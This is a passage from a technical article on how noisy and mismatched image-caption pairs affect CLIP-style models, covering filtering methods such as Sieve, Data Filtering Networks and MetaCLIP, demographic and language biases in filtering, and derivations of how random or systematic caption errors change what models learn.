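Filtering helped less with the largest pool than with the next largest. The best filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 17 points, from 45.9% to 63.1%, with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, but by 7 points with the full pool. Models with a large training budget may be less affected by bad pairs, or they may have less room to improve.

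### Errors the filter inherits

*Sieve* (Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each kind of mistake. A photo of a living room with the alt-text "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand" had a CLIP score of 0.30, enough to pass LAION's filter. A photo of an indoor pool with the alt-text "A view of the interior pool" scored 0.23 and would have failed.

Their explanation is that CLIP learned from captions with the same faults. Travel sites often put headlines about places to stay above photos of rooms, so a model trained on such pages learns to associate them. The pool caption may score badly because few pools in the training data had a plain description, or because similar photos came with other text. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't released the training set.

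Some nearly empty captions also pass the filter. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) lists captions such as "Tony Perry" and "Steam user avatar image" with CLIP scores of 0.273 to 0.281. These scores use mirror images of the pictures, because printed words in an image can inflate its score and are harder to read in reverse. BLIP, a model trained to judge whether a text matches an image, scored these pairs at 0.004 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

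Sieve replaces the direct comparison of image and text with a comparison of two texts. A captioning model trained on 14 million fairly clean pairs writes eight captions for the image. The program deletes phrases like "a photo of" from these captions and from the alt-text, because such phrases make unrelated texts look alike. A small language model S then turns each text into a vector, and the score is the best match:

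Sieve score = largest value of cos(S(written caption), S(alt-text))

For the living room image, the captioner wrote "a living room with a large window and a couch". This caption has little in common with the headline about Kaikoura, and the pair's Sieve score was only 0.12.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested Sieve on DataComp's two middle sizes. They kept the top 20% of pairs by Sieve score, or by an equal mix of Sieve and CLIP scores, and compared the results with those from the top 30% by CLIP score.

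| | CLIP score | Sieve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million pairs, average of 38 tasks | 32.8% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| 1.28 billion pairs, average of 38 tasks | 52.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| 1.28 billion pairs, retrieval | 46.6% | 52.0% | 51.1% |

Combining Sieve with the CLIP score beat the CLIP score alone by 2.6 points on the smaller pool and 1.7 on the larger. Sieve alone was slightly worse than the CLIP score on the larger pool, so it works better as an addition to the CLIP score than as a replacement.

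Another experiment supports the idea that filters inherit noise from their training data. The team filtered pairs with a captioner that had also been trained on 115 million noisy LAION pairs. Its makers had found that the extra data improved its captions, but the captioner was a worse filter. When the team kept 20% of the smaller pool, the average fell from 34.0% to 33.1%.

Models trained on Sieve's selection were worse at reading text in images and at guessing which country a photo came from. The Kaikoura headline describes a living room badly, but a model can still learn something from it about rooms in New Zealand, so whether such a pair is a false positive depends on what the model is for.

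### Filters trained on clean pairs

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, examined how a filter's training data affects it. They took 10 million pairs from CC-12M, a fairly clean web dataset, and replaced a growing share of them with unfiltered pairs. They trained a CLIP model on each mix, used it to filter DataComp's 128-million-pair pool, and trained a second model on the pairs the first model kept.

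As the share of unfiltered pairs in its training data grew, the first model's ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but its usefulness as a filter dropped almost immediately. With even a small share of unfiltered pairs, the datasets it selected were only slightly better than unfiltered ones.

One likely reason is that classification and filtering use the scores differently. To classify a photo of a jacket, a model only has to score "jacket" above the other category names for that photo. A filter has to compare scores across millions of different photos and texts, so it works less well if the model tends to give junk captions high scores. Fang and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy was generally a poor guide to how well a model filters. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's CLIP even though its ImageNet accuracy was about 30% lower.

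Data Filtering Networks built its best filter by training a small CLIP model on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, then fine-tuning it on three hand-labeled datasets, including ImageNet. The filter kept the 15% of CommonPool pairs that it scored highest. A CLIP model trained on those pairs reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for one trained on DataComp-1B. A larger model trained on pairs filtered from a pool of 42 billion reached 84.4%.

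Adding the 357 million checked pairs to the training set as well made almost no difference (81.3%), so these clean pairs were evidently more useful for choosing other data than as training data.

This filter isn't entirely free of web noise, because its training started from OpenAI's CLIP weights. Training it from scratch instead lowered results only slightly on DataComp's second-largest pool, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 67.8% to 67.4% and the average from 56.0% to 54.8%.

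The checked dataset is harder to replace because it is private. Fang and colleagues also trained a filter on about 30 million public pairs, and it did slightly better than OpenAI's CLIP, with 59.1% on ImageNet against 57.8%. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes another attempt, which started from OpenAI's weights and replaced the private set with the public CC-12M. It reached 34.2% on ImageNet, compared with 37.1% for the original filter on DataComp's 128-million-pair pool.

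### Which people, places and languages the filter removes

Hong and colleagues examined whose pictures a filter discards, which average test scores don't show. They used the smallest version of CommonPool, with 12.8 million pairs. They scored every pair with ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30%, as DataComp does, which left 3.84 million. For each group they calculated a pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept.

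CommonPool has no information about who is in a picture, so they had to infer it:

| What they labeled | How | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | Search of captions for 22 word patterns, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "women" | 12.8 million pairs |
| Gender and age | Amazon's face-analysis software | 100,000 images, of which 11,000 had exactly one face |
| Gender and race | Closest matches, by CLIP vector, among photos of people who had reported their own | The same 11,000 images |
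| Language | Language-detection software | 100,000 captions |
| Country | Ending of the web address, and location of the server | 12.8 million and 770,000 pairs |
| Type of website | Cloudflare's site categories | About 400,000 pairs |

Captions with the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the CLIP-score filter much less often than captions with other identity terms. The team left "black" and "white" out of the comparison because they mostly described clothes.

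Some of the differences followed stereotypes. Captions with "queen", "girl", or Asian or Latin American terms passed the filter more often when they mentioned women than when they mentioned men. The reverse was true for captions with "technology", "career" or "European".

Before filtering, Amazon's software labeled 42.1% more faces as male than female. Faces labeled male had a pass rate 3.8 percentage points higher, which widened the gap to 63.9%. Hong and colleagues call it exclusion amplification when the filter removes a larger share of a group that is already underrepresented. Girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but among people over about 20, males passed more often.

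Race didn't follow the same pattern. Two-thirds of the faces were closest to the reference photos of White people, but this group passed the filter less often than the Black and Latino groups. The Asian group passed least often. These labels reflect how CLIP arranges faces, which may differ from how the people pictured would describe themselves.

The clearest difference was in language. English made up 35.5% of captions before filtering, and 48% of English captions passed. Since the overall pass rate was 30%, captions in other languages must have passed only about 20% of the time on average, and English must have made up about 57% of the filtered set. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates.

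OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so it struggles with other languages. Hong and colleagues argue that the same bias affects LAION's multilingual data. That claim needs a separate test, because LAION filtered those pairs with a multilingual model and a lower threshold.

Pages from Western countries also passed more often than pages from elsewhere, whether the team judged a page's country by web address or by server location. Among pages with English text, the gap was smaller and in some comparisons disappeared, so language seems to explain much of the gap, though not all of it.

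Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 points above the next category. This makes sense because these sites depend on literal descriptions to sell their pictures, but it means the training set includes many images that people normally pay for. American and British news sites had higher pass rates than news sites from other countries. About a quarter of the pairs from pages that Cloudflare classed as sexual or violent passed, and Hong and colleagues estimate that about 33 million such pairs in the full CommonPool would pass the filter.

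These rates don't show that CLIP scored a pair lower because of who was in it. Captions with the word "lesbian" may come more often from news stories or pornography, where the text tends to describe the picture badly. One test would be to add or remove the identity term in a caption, keep the image the same, and measure how much the score changes.

### Matching by word list

OpenAI selected CLIP's training data using a list of 500,000 search terms. It couldn't have used CLIP scores, because the model didn't exist yet. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the search-term procedure from OpenAI's brief description and called the result MetaCLIP.

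The terms come from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. The first step keeps a pair only if its text contains at least one of these terms. This removed about half of the English pairs collected and left 1.6 billion, with an average of 3.5 terms each.

The second step stops common terms from dominating. Just 16,000 of the 500,000 terms accounted for 94.5% of all matches, and "photo" alone had 54 million. Xu and colleagues kept OpenAI's limit of 20,000 pairs per term. A term with more matches than that selects each of its pairs with probability

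p = 20,000 / number of matches

and a rarer term selects all of its pairs. A pair stays in the dataset if any of its terms selects it, so

P(kept) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose "waterproof" has 400,000 matches and "jacket" has 2 million. Their probabilities are then 5% and 1%, so a caption with only these two terms is kept with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%. If "goatskin" has 900 matches, the butter churn pair that failed the CLIP filter is certain to be kept. The raincoat with the garlic-press caption could also be kept, because this method doesn't use the image.

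Even so, it worked better than filtering by CLIP score in a comparison with the same small model and the same amount of training:

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected English pairs | 400 million | 57.4% |
| LAION-400M | 407 million | 60.0% |
| MetaCLIP, matching only | 400 million | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 63.4% |
| MetaCLIP, matching and balancing | 400 million | 65.5% |

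With the more accurate ViT-B/16, MetaCLIP's data gave 70.8% and OpenAI's gave 68.3%. The gap was smaller with the larger ViT-L/14, at 76.2% and 75.5%. Balancing matters more than quantity here, since training the small model on all 1.6 billion matched pairs without balancing gave only 61.9%.

Balancing also improved the fit between images and captions. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate the fit of 100 random pairs from the balanced data and 100 from the unbalanced data on a five-point scale. The average was 4.41 for the balanced pairs and 3.72 for the unbalanced ones. Very common terms often come from uninformative text such as "untitled photo", so limiting how often they appear removes many bad captions without checking the images.

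Filtering with word lists doesn't always work better than filtering by CLIP score. When Xu and colleagues applied their word-list method to DataComp's pool, a ViT-L/14 model reached 76.7% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for DataComp-1B. DataComp-1B had an advantage on this test because its builders used ImageNet photos to help select the data.

### Results from 100 billion unfiltered pairs

Hong and colleagues counted the pairs that a filter removed but didn't train models on the remaining pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models on the pairs left after filtering in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion pairs and removed only harmful images and personal data, without filtering for caption quality or language.

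From this collection, the team drew two sets of 5 billion English pairs, one chosen by CLIP score and the other at random. The model trained on the CLIP-filtered set did better on standard tests such as ImageNet but worse on tests of cultural diversity, which include recognizing household objects and landmarks from many parts of the world. Both sets were in English, so the loss can't be due only to the filter's preference for English. A model trained on a third set, chosen by a classifier that the team trained on its own web data, also did worse on cultural diversity than the model trained on the random set.

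They also compared 100 billion unfiltered pairs with a random 10 billion, using the same amount of training. For their largest model, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%. Dollar Street is a collection of household photos from around the world, and the model's accuracy at identifying where they were taken rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. The extra unfiltered data mainly helped with subjects that are rare in smaller sets, so a builder who checks only ImageNet would see little reason to keep it.

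Rare languages may need more than additional data. Seven of them, including Telugu and Swahili, made up 0.8% of the collection combined. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1% by repeating its pairs, which improved results in those languages and slightly worsened results in common ones. They note that this agrees with Meta CLIP 2 (2025), which extends MetaCLIP's word lists and limits to languages other than English. Another way to keep good images with poor captions is to have a model rewrite the captions.

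### How strict to be

A stricter filter doesn't always produce a better model, even on a test of how well the model understands captions. In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) ranked the pairs in CC-3M by CLIP score and trained a small CLIP model on each of six shares of them, with the same number of training steps each time. Their main test was SugarCrepe, in which a model chooses between a true caption and one with a changed object, attribute or relation, so guessing would score 50%.

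| Share of pairs kept | SugarCrepe | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 (simple object photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.69% | 7.41% | 45.69% |
| 90% | 57.86% | 7.49% | 44.88% |
| 80% | 57.82% | 7.46% | 46.85% |
| 70% | 58.34% | 7.56% | 45.73% |
| 60% | 58.10% | 7.59% | 43.74% |
| 50% | 57.92% | 7.48% | 42.49% |

SugarCrepe scores peaked when 70% of the pairs were kept. This was an exploratory sweep with a single random seed, and the scores varied by only 0.65 points, so the peak might be elsewhere in another run. The 70% also can't be compared with DataComp's 30%, because Google had already filtered CC-3M heavily.

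Go and colleagues think CLIP scores are useful for removing obvious mismatches but can't rank the remaining pairs by how much their captions teach. A caption can score well because of one prominent object, even if the rest of it adds nothing. Their alternative starts with the top 70% and tests the captions phrase by phrase. It replaces the main word of a phrase with a meaningless one and measures the drop in CLIP score:

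drop = score(image, original caption) − score(image, altered caption)

One filtering method averages the drops for each caption and keeps the half of CC-3M with the highest averages. On a test of relations between objects, a model trained on these pairs scored 1.00 point higher than one trained on the top half by CLIP score, and 1.91 points higher than one trained on the full dataset.

The method can find captions in which most words don't affect the score, but it doesn't check whether the words are true. Go and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the drops in score. If that model has learned to match alpacas with the word "llama", replacing "llama" in the alpaca caption will lower the score, and the wrong word will count in the caption's favor.

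## Why training survives randomly mismatched captions

Filters leave some unrelated captions in the training data, yet models trained on it still recognize jackets and cats. This is largely because mismatches, when they are random, weaken all of a model's associations somewhat but don't teach it any particular false one.

### What a contrastive model converges to

The contrastive loss from the raincoat example got its usual name, InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For an image x and a batch of N texts, it is

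loss = −log [ f(x, true text) / (f(x, y₁) + … + f(x, y_N)) ]

where f is the model's score for a pair. In CLIP, f is e raised to the power of the scale factor times the cosine similarity.

To find the best possible score, imagine a guesser who knows exactly how often every text occurs with every image. One text in the batch came with x, and the rest are random texts from the dataset. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the guesser should give text yᵢ the probability

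r(x, yᵢ) / (r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, y_N)), where r(x, y) = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))

The ratio r is how many times more often the image and text occur together than they would if the captions were shuffled. If "yellow raincoat" is the caption for one in a million images overall but one in a thousand photos like Harlow's, r is 1,000. An r of 1 means the text is as common with this image as with images in general, and an r below 1 means it is rarer.

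The loss is lowest when f is proportional to r, whatever the batch size. For CLIP, this means

scale factor × cosine similarity = log r + a constant

The loss doesn't determine the constant's value, but in CLIP the constant is the same for every pair. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes it as an arbitrary term that depends on only one of the two inputs, which would let it differ from image to image. CLIP matches images to texts and texts to images, so the term has to depend only on the image and also only on the text, which means it can't vary with either. Because its value is unknown, *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) warns against reading r directly off the scores, which can rank pairs but aren't the probabilities that they match.

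### Swapping captions at random

Now replace a share h of the captions with captions drawn at random from the same dataset. Each image and each text is as common as before, so p(x) and p(y) don't change. Only the pairing does:

new p(x, y) = (1 − h) p(x, y) + h p(x) p(y)

Dividing by p(x) p(y) gives the new ratio:

new r = (1 − h) r + h

The new ratio rises whenever the old one does, so the order of candidate captions stays the same. With 30% of captions swapped (h = 0.3), the values are:

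| Clean r | log r | New r | log of new r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 700.3 | 6.55 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 7.3 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.3007 | −1.20 |

The new ratio is only slightly lower for good matches, but it is much higher for bad ones because it can't fall below h, however badly the text fits. Any caption can appear with any image in this data, so an accurate model doesn't rule out any pair. The model can still rank pairs, but it can no longer identify a mismatch with certainty.

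The swaps affect probabilities most when there are many candidates. Take a raincoat photo and three category names, where the right name has an r of 1,000 and the two wrong ones each have an r of 0.001. The right name gets a probability of over 99.9% with or without the swaps. With 9,999 wrong names instead of two, the right one gets 99% from a model trained on clean data and 19% from a model trained on the swapped data, though it still ranks first in both cases.

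Swapped captions also narrow the gap between good and bad CLIP scores. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scale factor of ALIGN, a CLIP-like model, settled at about 64. At that scale, the best and worst pairs in the table would differ in cosine similarity by 0.22 with clean data and by 0.12 with swapped data. The scale factor might also change with swapped data, since the model learns it.

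The derivation assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent any table of ratios, and training that reaches the optimum. It also assumes that the swaps are unrelated to what the image shows. Real training sets are finite, and CLIP represents each image with only a few hundred numbers, so random mismatches can do more harm than the formula implies.

### Captioners and image generators

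A captioner learns p(y | x), the probability of a text given the image. Random swaps turn this into

new p(y | x) = (1 − h) p(y | x) + h p(y)

With 30% of captions swapped, a perfectly trained captioner would produce a random caption from the dataset 30% of the time. For example, it might caption Harlow's raincoat "Stainless steel garlic press".

Random caption swaps can change how a captioner ranks captions, because they raise the probability of text that is common across the dataset. Suppose "woman in a yellow raincoat" has a 2% probability for a photo and is very rare in the dataset, while "stock photo" has a 1% probability for the photo and makes up 4% of all captions. If 30% of captions are swapped, the raincoat caption falls to about 1.4%, and "stock photo" rises to 0.7% + 1.2% = 1.9%. A contrastive model would still rank the raincoat caption higher, because it divides each caption's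 probability by how common the caption is.

Captioners write one word at a time, and the opening words affect how much the image matters for the rest. If r is the ratio for the image and the words so far, the next word comes from a mixture in which the image-based prediction has the weight

(1 − h) r / ((1 − h) r + h)

After an opening that fits the photo well (r = 1,000), this weight is 99.96%. After "Stainless steel" (r = 0.001), it is 0.2%, and the captioner continues almost as if there were no image. This is the right strategy for the training data, because a caption whose opening fits the photo this poorly has almost always been swapped. This does not settle whether such training also changes how much a model relies on text from a user.

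An image generator learns the reverse probability:

new p(x | y) = (1 − h) p(x | y) + h p(x)

Asked for a yellow raincoat, it would draw a random picture from the dataset 30% of the time. Image generators in use don't behave like this, and one reason may be classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, give the usual formula. At each step, the generator predicts the static to remove from the picture, once with the prompt and once with a blank prompt, and combines the two:

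prediction = blank + s × (prompted − blank)

Guidance with a scale s above 1 favors images roughly in proportion to p(x) × r^s, where p(x) is an image's overall probability and r is how many times more likely the image becomes given the prompt. Suppose one image in a thousand fits the prompt and has an r of 1,000, while the rest have an r of 0. After 30% of captions are swapped at random, r becomes 700.3 for the images that fit and 0.3 for the rest. Unrelated images then make up 30% of the output without guidance (s = 1), but only about 0.02% with s = 2. Real generators only approximate this result because they apply the formula separately at each step, but the example suggests that guidance can remove most of the effect of random mismatches. How faithfully a generator follows a detailed prompt also depends on what the captions leave out.

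### Can more data make up for noise?

ALIGN was an early large-scale test of noisy captions. Jia and colleagues collected 1.8 billion pairs in the same way as Google's Conceptual Captions but skipped most of the cleaning. They dropped texts that were shared by more than 10 images, such as "alt_img" and "1920x1080", were shorter than three words or longer than 20, or contained very rare words. The remaining captions included "file london barge race 2 jpg". The model reached 76.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's CLIP.

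The experiment tested how quantity trades off against quality by training the same model on random subsets of this data and on CC-3M, the cleaned Conceptual Captions set of about 3 million pairs. The retrieval columns give the share of MS-COCO queries whose right answer ranked first. The ImageNet column shows how often the most similar training photo belonged to the same category as the test photo.

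| Training data | Finding the text | Finding the image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 18.9% | 15.5% | 48.7% |
| ALIGN, 3 million pairs | 8.1% | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| ALIGN, 6 million pairs | 15.8% | 11.9% | 47.9% |
| ALIGN, 12 million pairs | 23.8% | 17.5% | 51.4% |
| ALIGN, all 1.8 billion pairs | 55.4% | 41.7% | 69.3% |

With equal amounts of data, training on the noisy captions gave much worse results than training on the clean set. Four times as much noisy data beat the clean set on every measure, and noisy data is far easier to collect. But a model needs to be large to benefit from the extra data. When Jia and colleagues trained a much smaller model, using all of the ALIGN data instead of 10% raised the first score only from 36.7% to 37.4%.

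This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random mismatches. The two datasets also differ in subject matter and writing style, and many ALIGN captions are clumsy but still related to their images. The filter on repeated texts also removed some of the most regular errors, which may have made the remaining noise less harmful.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, also found that having more data could matter more than having cleaner data. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos and trained CLIP models with and without a filter for English captions. When the captions included titles, descriptions and tags, the filter cut the set to 367,000 pairs, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5%. When they included only titles, it cut the set to 197,000 pairs, and accuracy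 fell from 26.2% to 15.7%. DataComp's best filters improved results despite discarding most of their pool, but that pool had billions of pairs. The Flickr set was much smaller, and 94% of its photos had the right category name somewhere in their text before filtering.

### Experiments with deliberate noise

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, added noise on purpose to compare two contrastive losses. Their model, SigLIP, doesn't choose the right text from a batch. It decides separately for each image and text whether they belong together, with

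P(match) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t × cosine similarity + b))

where t and b are numbers learned in training. They trained SigLIP models and ordinary CLIP-style models on 3.6 billion examples, with five kinds of corruption at various rates:

- replacing images with random pixels
- replacing texts with random word fragments
- shuffling part of the pairing within a batch
- corrupting both images and texts
- doing all of these at once

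SigLIP stayed ahead under every kind of corruption as the noise increased. Only the shuffling randomly mismatches real images and real captions. A string of random word fragments looks nothing like a caption, so a model could learn to recognize and ignore it.

The derivation doesn't predict SigLIP's advantage. With unlimited data and a batch of N pairs, SigLIP's best score for a pair is log r − log(N − 1). This is the log of the same ratio r that CLIP learns, minus a known constant, and random swaps change r in the same way for both. The advantage must come from how the two losses behave in finite training.

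For a direct measurement of what random swaps cost, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, swapped 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the captions in YFCC15M, the Flickr dataset. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each version. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily:

| Captions swapped | Zero-shot accuracy |
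|---|---|
| 0% | 32.64% |
| 5% | 30.86% |
| 10% | 29.54% |
| 20% | 27.72% |
| 30% | 26.53% |

The model kept about four-fifths of its accuracy with 30% of the captions swapped. The dataset already had many mismatched pairs before any were swapped, since Udandarao and colleagues found no shared concept between image and text in 36% of YFCC-15M pairs. The drop in accuracy therefore measures only the effect of adding more mismatches.

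Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested the image encoders by themselves. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output for a new task. On 14 tasks where the training and test images came from the same source, encoders trained with 5% or 10% of captions swapped were more accurate than the one trained with none swapped. When the test images were of a different kind from the training images, such as sketches instead of photos, any amount of swapping made results worse.

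Their explanation is based on how the encoder's output vectors spread out. For a set of images, singular values measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The team computed two quantities from them:

- **Singular value entropy** is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is a singular value's share of the total. It is high when the variation is spread evenly over many directions.
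- **The largest singular value ratio** is −log q₁, where q₁ is the largest share. It is high when no direction dominates.

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.64 and a ratio of 0.22. Values of 4, 3 and 3 give 1.09 and 0.92. Swapping captions moved the encoders toward the second, more even pattern. The team argues that a little extra spread gives a new classifier more features to use, but too much means the encoder has used its capacity to fit noise. They think the strongest directions carry over best to unfamiliar images, so weakening them reduces performance on those images.

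This evidence is partly correlational, but the team also tried to change the spread directly. They added a small network after the frozen encoder and trained it to keep the strongest direction strong and to reduce overlap between features. Results improved on both kinds of task, and the encoder trained without swaps became the best on the 14 same-source tasks. The small network didn't have this effect without those training goals, which supports the explanation.

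The results also qualify the finding by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues that CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of images comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images, and little from language. The versions of YFCC15M with swapped captions all contain the same images, yet accuracy on unfamiliar images fell while accuracy on familiar ones rose. Captions can evidently affect this ability too, at least when they are mismatched.

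A little noise helped image generators as well. Chen, Han and colleagues swapped up to 20% of the captions in CC-3M, trained generators from scratch, and used each one to generate 50,000 images from MS-COCO captions. With up to 7.5% of captions swapped, the images were more realistic and varied by standard measures than those from a generator trained on the original captions, and they matched their prompts better by CLIP score. With more swaps, nearly all the measures got worse, though some stayed better than with the original captions.

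The benefit of mismatched captions has been attributed to less copying. A generator trained on a small dataset can learn to reproduce the training images that go with a caption, and unreliable captions make this harder. The proof that mismatches help uses a simplified model, with small random changes to the caption's vector instead of swapped captions. Adding such changes during training also improved real generators, so builders can get the benefit without wrong captions. A dataset of billions of images may leave less room for improvement, because copying is probably less of a problem at that scale.

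### The cost with limited data

The derivation says nothing about how much more data a noisy dataset needs. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, worked this out for a simplified model. In a matching pair, the image and text come from the same hidden cause, plus some noise. In a mismatched pair, they come from two unrelated causes. Both encoders are linear, meaning that they only multiply the input by a table of numbers. If η is the share of matching pairs and n is the total number of pairs, the error after training is proportional to

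1 / (η √n)

With 30% random mismatches, η is 0.7, so a million pairs are as useful as 0.7² × 1 million = 490,000 clean ones. Deleting the 300,000 mismatched pairs would leave 700,000 clean ones, so training on the mismatches is worse than removing them. By the same arithmetic, swapping 30% of the captions in YFCC15M should hurt a model about as much as discarding half the pairs. Training a model on a random half of the unswapped dataset would test this.

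Pareek and colleagues also analyzed filtering with a model trained on the noisy data itself. The procedure trains a model on half of the pairs, uses it to score the other half, keeps those above a threshold and trains again. Random mismatches shrink all the first model's expected scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and the filter still works. With the best threshold and a fairly high share of matching pairs, the error is at most proportional to

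1 / √(η n)

After filtering, the error depends on η just as it would if someone had removed every mismatch by hand. When matching pairs are scarce, the error can stop depending on η if there is enough data to train the first model. Some randomly paired captions fit their images by luck, such as a garlic-press caption paired with a photo of another garlic press, and the filter keeps those too. A simulation with 10 million artificial pairs agreed with these formulas.

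*Data Filtering Networks* found that filters became nearly useless when even a small share of their training data was unfiltered web pairs. This seems to conflict with the formulas, but they cover only random mismatches, and unfiltered pairs also include stock phrases that recur with certain kinds of pictures. The filters also weren't linear and trained on only 10 million pairs.

Small datasets can also make a model overconfident, the opposite of what the derivation predicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MODEST-ALIGN*, trace this to how the loss treats unlikely pairs. If the model gives the listed caption a probability p, training pulls the image and caption together with a strength of 1 − p. In the earlier example, p was 0.74 for the raincoat and its own title, so the pull is 0.26. If the listed caption is instead about a garlic press and p is 0.001, the pull is 0.999. In a huge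 dataset, the pulls from mismatched pairs point in all directions and largely cancel out, but a model that sees a small dataset many times can memorize those pairs.

Liu and colleagues handle mismatched captions partly by softening the training target. The listed caption gets a target probability slightly under 1, and the other captions in the batch share the rest equally. In a large batch, this has almost the same effect on the best possible scores as randomly swapping captions, because it adds a constant to every ratio. ALIGN was trained the same way, with 10% of the target spread over the batch. Both methods therefore limit how certain the model can be that a pair doesn't match. Liu and colleagues' model outperformed CLIP at finding MS-COCO captions with only 3.5 million training pairs, but it started from encoders already trained by others on images and on text, so the softer target can't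 account for the whole result.

Incomplete captions can also cause overconfidence. In *Text as Partial Constraint*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested existing CLIP-type models on images with several valid captions each. The more an image's captions differed, the more its position in search results depended on which caption was used. Confident errors were concentrated where the match relied on details specific to one caption. The formula for random swaps doesn't cover these omissions, because each caption does describe its image.

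### When the error depends on the image

In the derivation, a wrong caption is a random draw from the dataset. If the errors depend on the image, wrong captions come from a distribution q(y | x) instead, and the captions that a model learns from follow

new p(y | x) = (1 − h) p(y | x) + h q(y | x)

The added term now varies from image to image, so dividing by how common the text is doesn't reduce it to a constant. The term can raise a wrong caption's score above the right one's.

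Take a dataset of 10 million pairs with 1,000 photos of alpacas, 1,000 of llamas and 9,000 of alpaca-wool sweaters. With correct captions, "alpaca" appears with the alpacas and the sweaters, 10,000 pairs in all. Now suppose sellers write "llama" under 700 of the alpaca photos. For a photo of an alpaca, the ratios become:

| Word | Share of alpaca photos with this word | Share of all pairs with this word | r |
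|---|---|---|---|
| "alpaca" | 30% | 0.093% | 323 |
| "llama" | 70% | 0.017% | 4,118 |

A contrastive model that learned these ratios perfectly would call the alpaca a llama, even though only 0.007% of the captions in the dataset are wrong. Swapping 30% of the captions at random would have left the order of the ratios intact. More data from the same sellers wouldn't help, because the ratios would stay the same.

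The result depends on the model's task. Without the sweaters, "alpaca" would appear only with alpacas, and its ratio would be 10,000. A contrastive model would still answer correctly despite the 700 errors. A captioner would write "llama" with or without the sweaters, because 70% of the alpaca photos are captioned "llama" and only 30% "alpaca". An image generator asked for a llama would draw an alpaca 41% of the time, since 700 of the 1,700 photos with that word show alpacas. Guidance with s = 2 would reduce this only to about 33%, although it almost eliminated random images.

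Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, tested how training errors that depend on the image affect a vision-language model. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to questions about images, such as calling giraffes horses, and used these in 60,000 of 100,000 training examples. The model's average score on 11 tests fell from 61.7 to 39.1. Training on a clean set of 40,000 examples gave 59.3, so the model would have done much better with only the correct examples.

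Much of the lost ability was still in the model. When Gou and colleagues disabled the 1.4% of weights most specific to the wrong answers, the score rose to 57.1. When they left one type of question uncorrupted in training, the model answered that type almost as well as a model trained on clean data. It seems to have learned to give wrong answers to certain kinds of question while keeping the ability to answer them correctly. The errors were added late in training, after the image encoder and language model had already learned from other data. Errors present from the start might be harder to undo.

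Such errors also make it harder to use a model's own predictions to clean its training data. A common method discards examples the model gives a low probability, but a model trained on wrong answers learns to give them a higher probability. Gou and colleagues used each model to pick out correct examples from a set in which half were wrong. For a model trained on 50% wrong answers, a threshold loose enough to find a quarter of the correct examples produced a selection that was under 70% correct. Prompting the same model to judge whether each answer was correct raised this to over 90%, except with the smallest language model they tried.

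Researchers still often use random shuffling to stand in for web noise. *Not All Pairs Align* (2026), a study of matching sound with video, shuffled the audio of 15% of its training clips to match its rough estimate of the noise in internet data. In many of the clips, sound and picture already matched poorly before the shuffling. A model's performance on the shuffled clips measures how well it copes with random mismatches, but a recurring error, such as alpacas captioned "llama", needs a separate test.

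## How captions that repeat the text in an image teach models to read it

Some captions are true but teach a model little about what an image shows. Suppose the cover of Harlow's online catalogue shows a woman in a yellow raincoat under the words "Harlow Autumn Catalogue", and the alt-text repeats those words. A model can match the cover to its caption by reading the words, without recognizing the raincoat. About half the images in web-scale datasets contain embedded text, meaning words visible in the image itself, and captions often copy it.

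### Why reading makes matching easy

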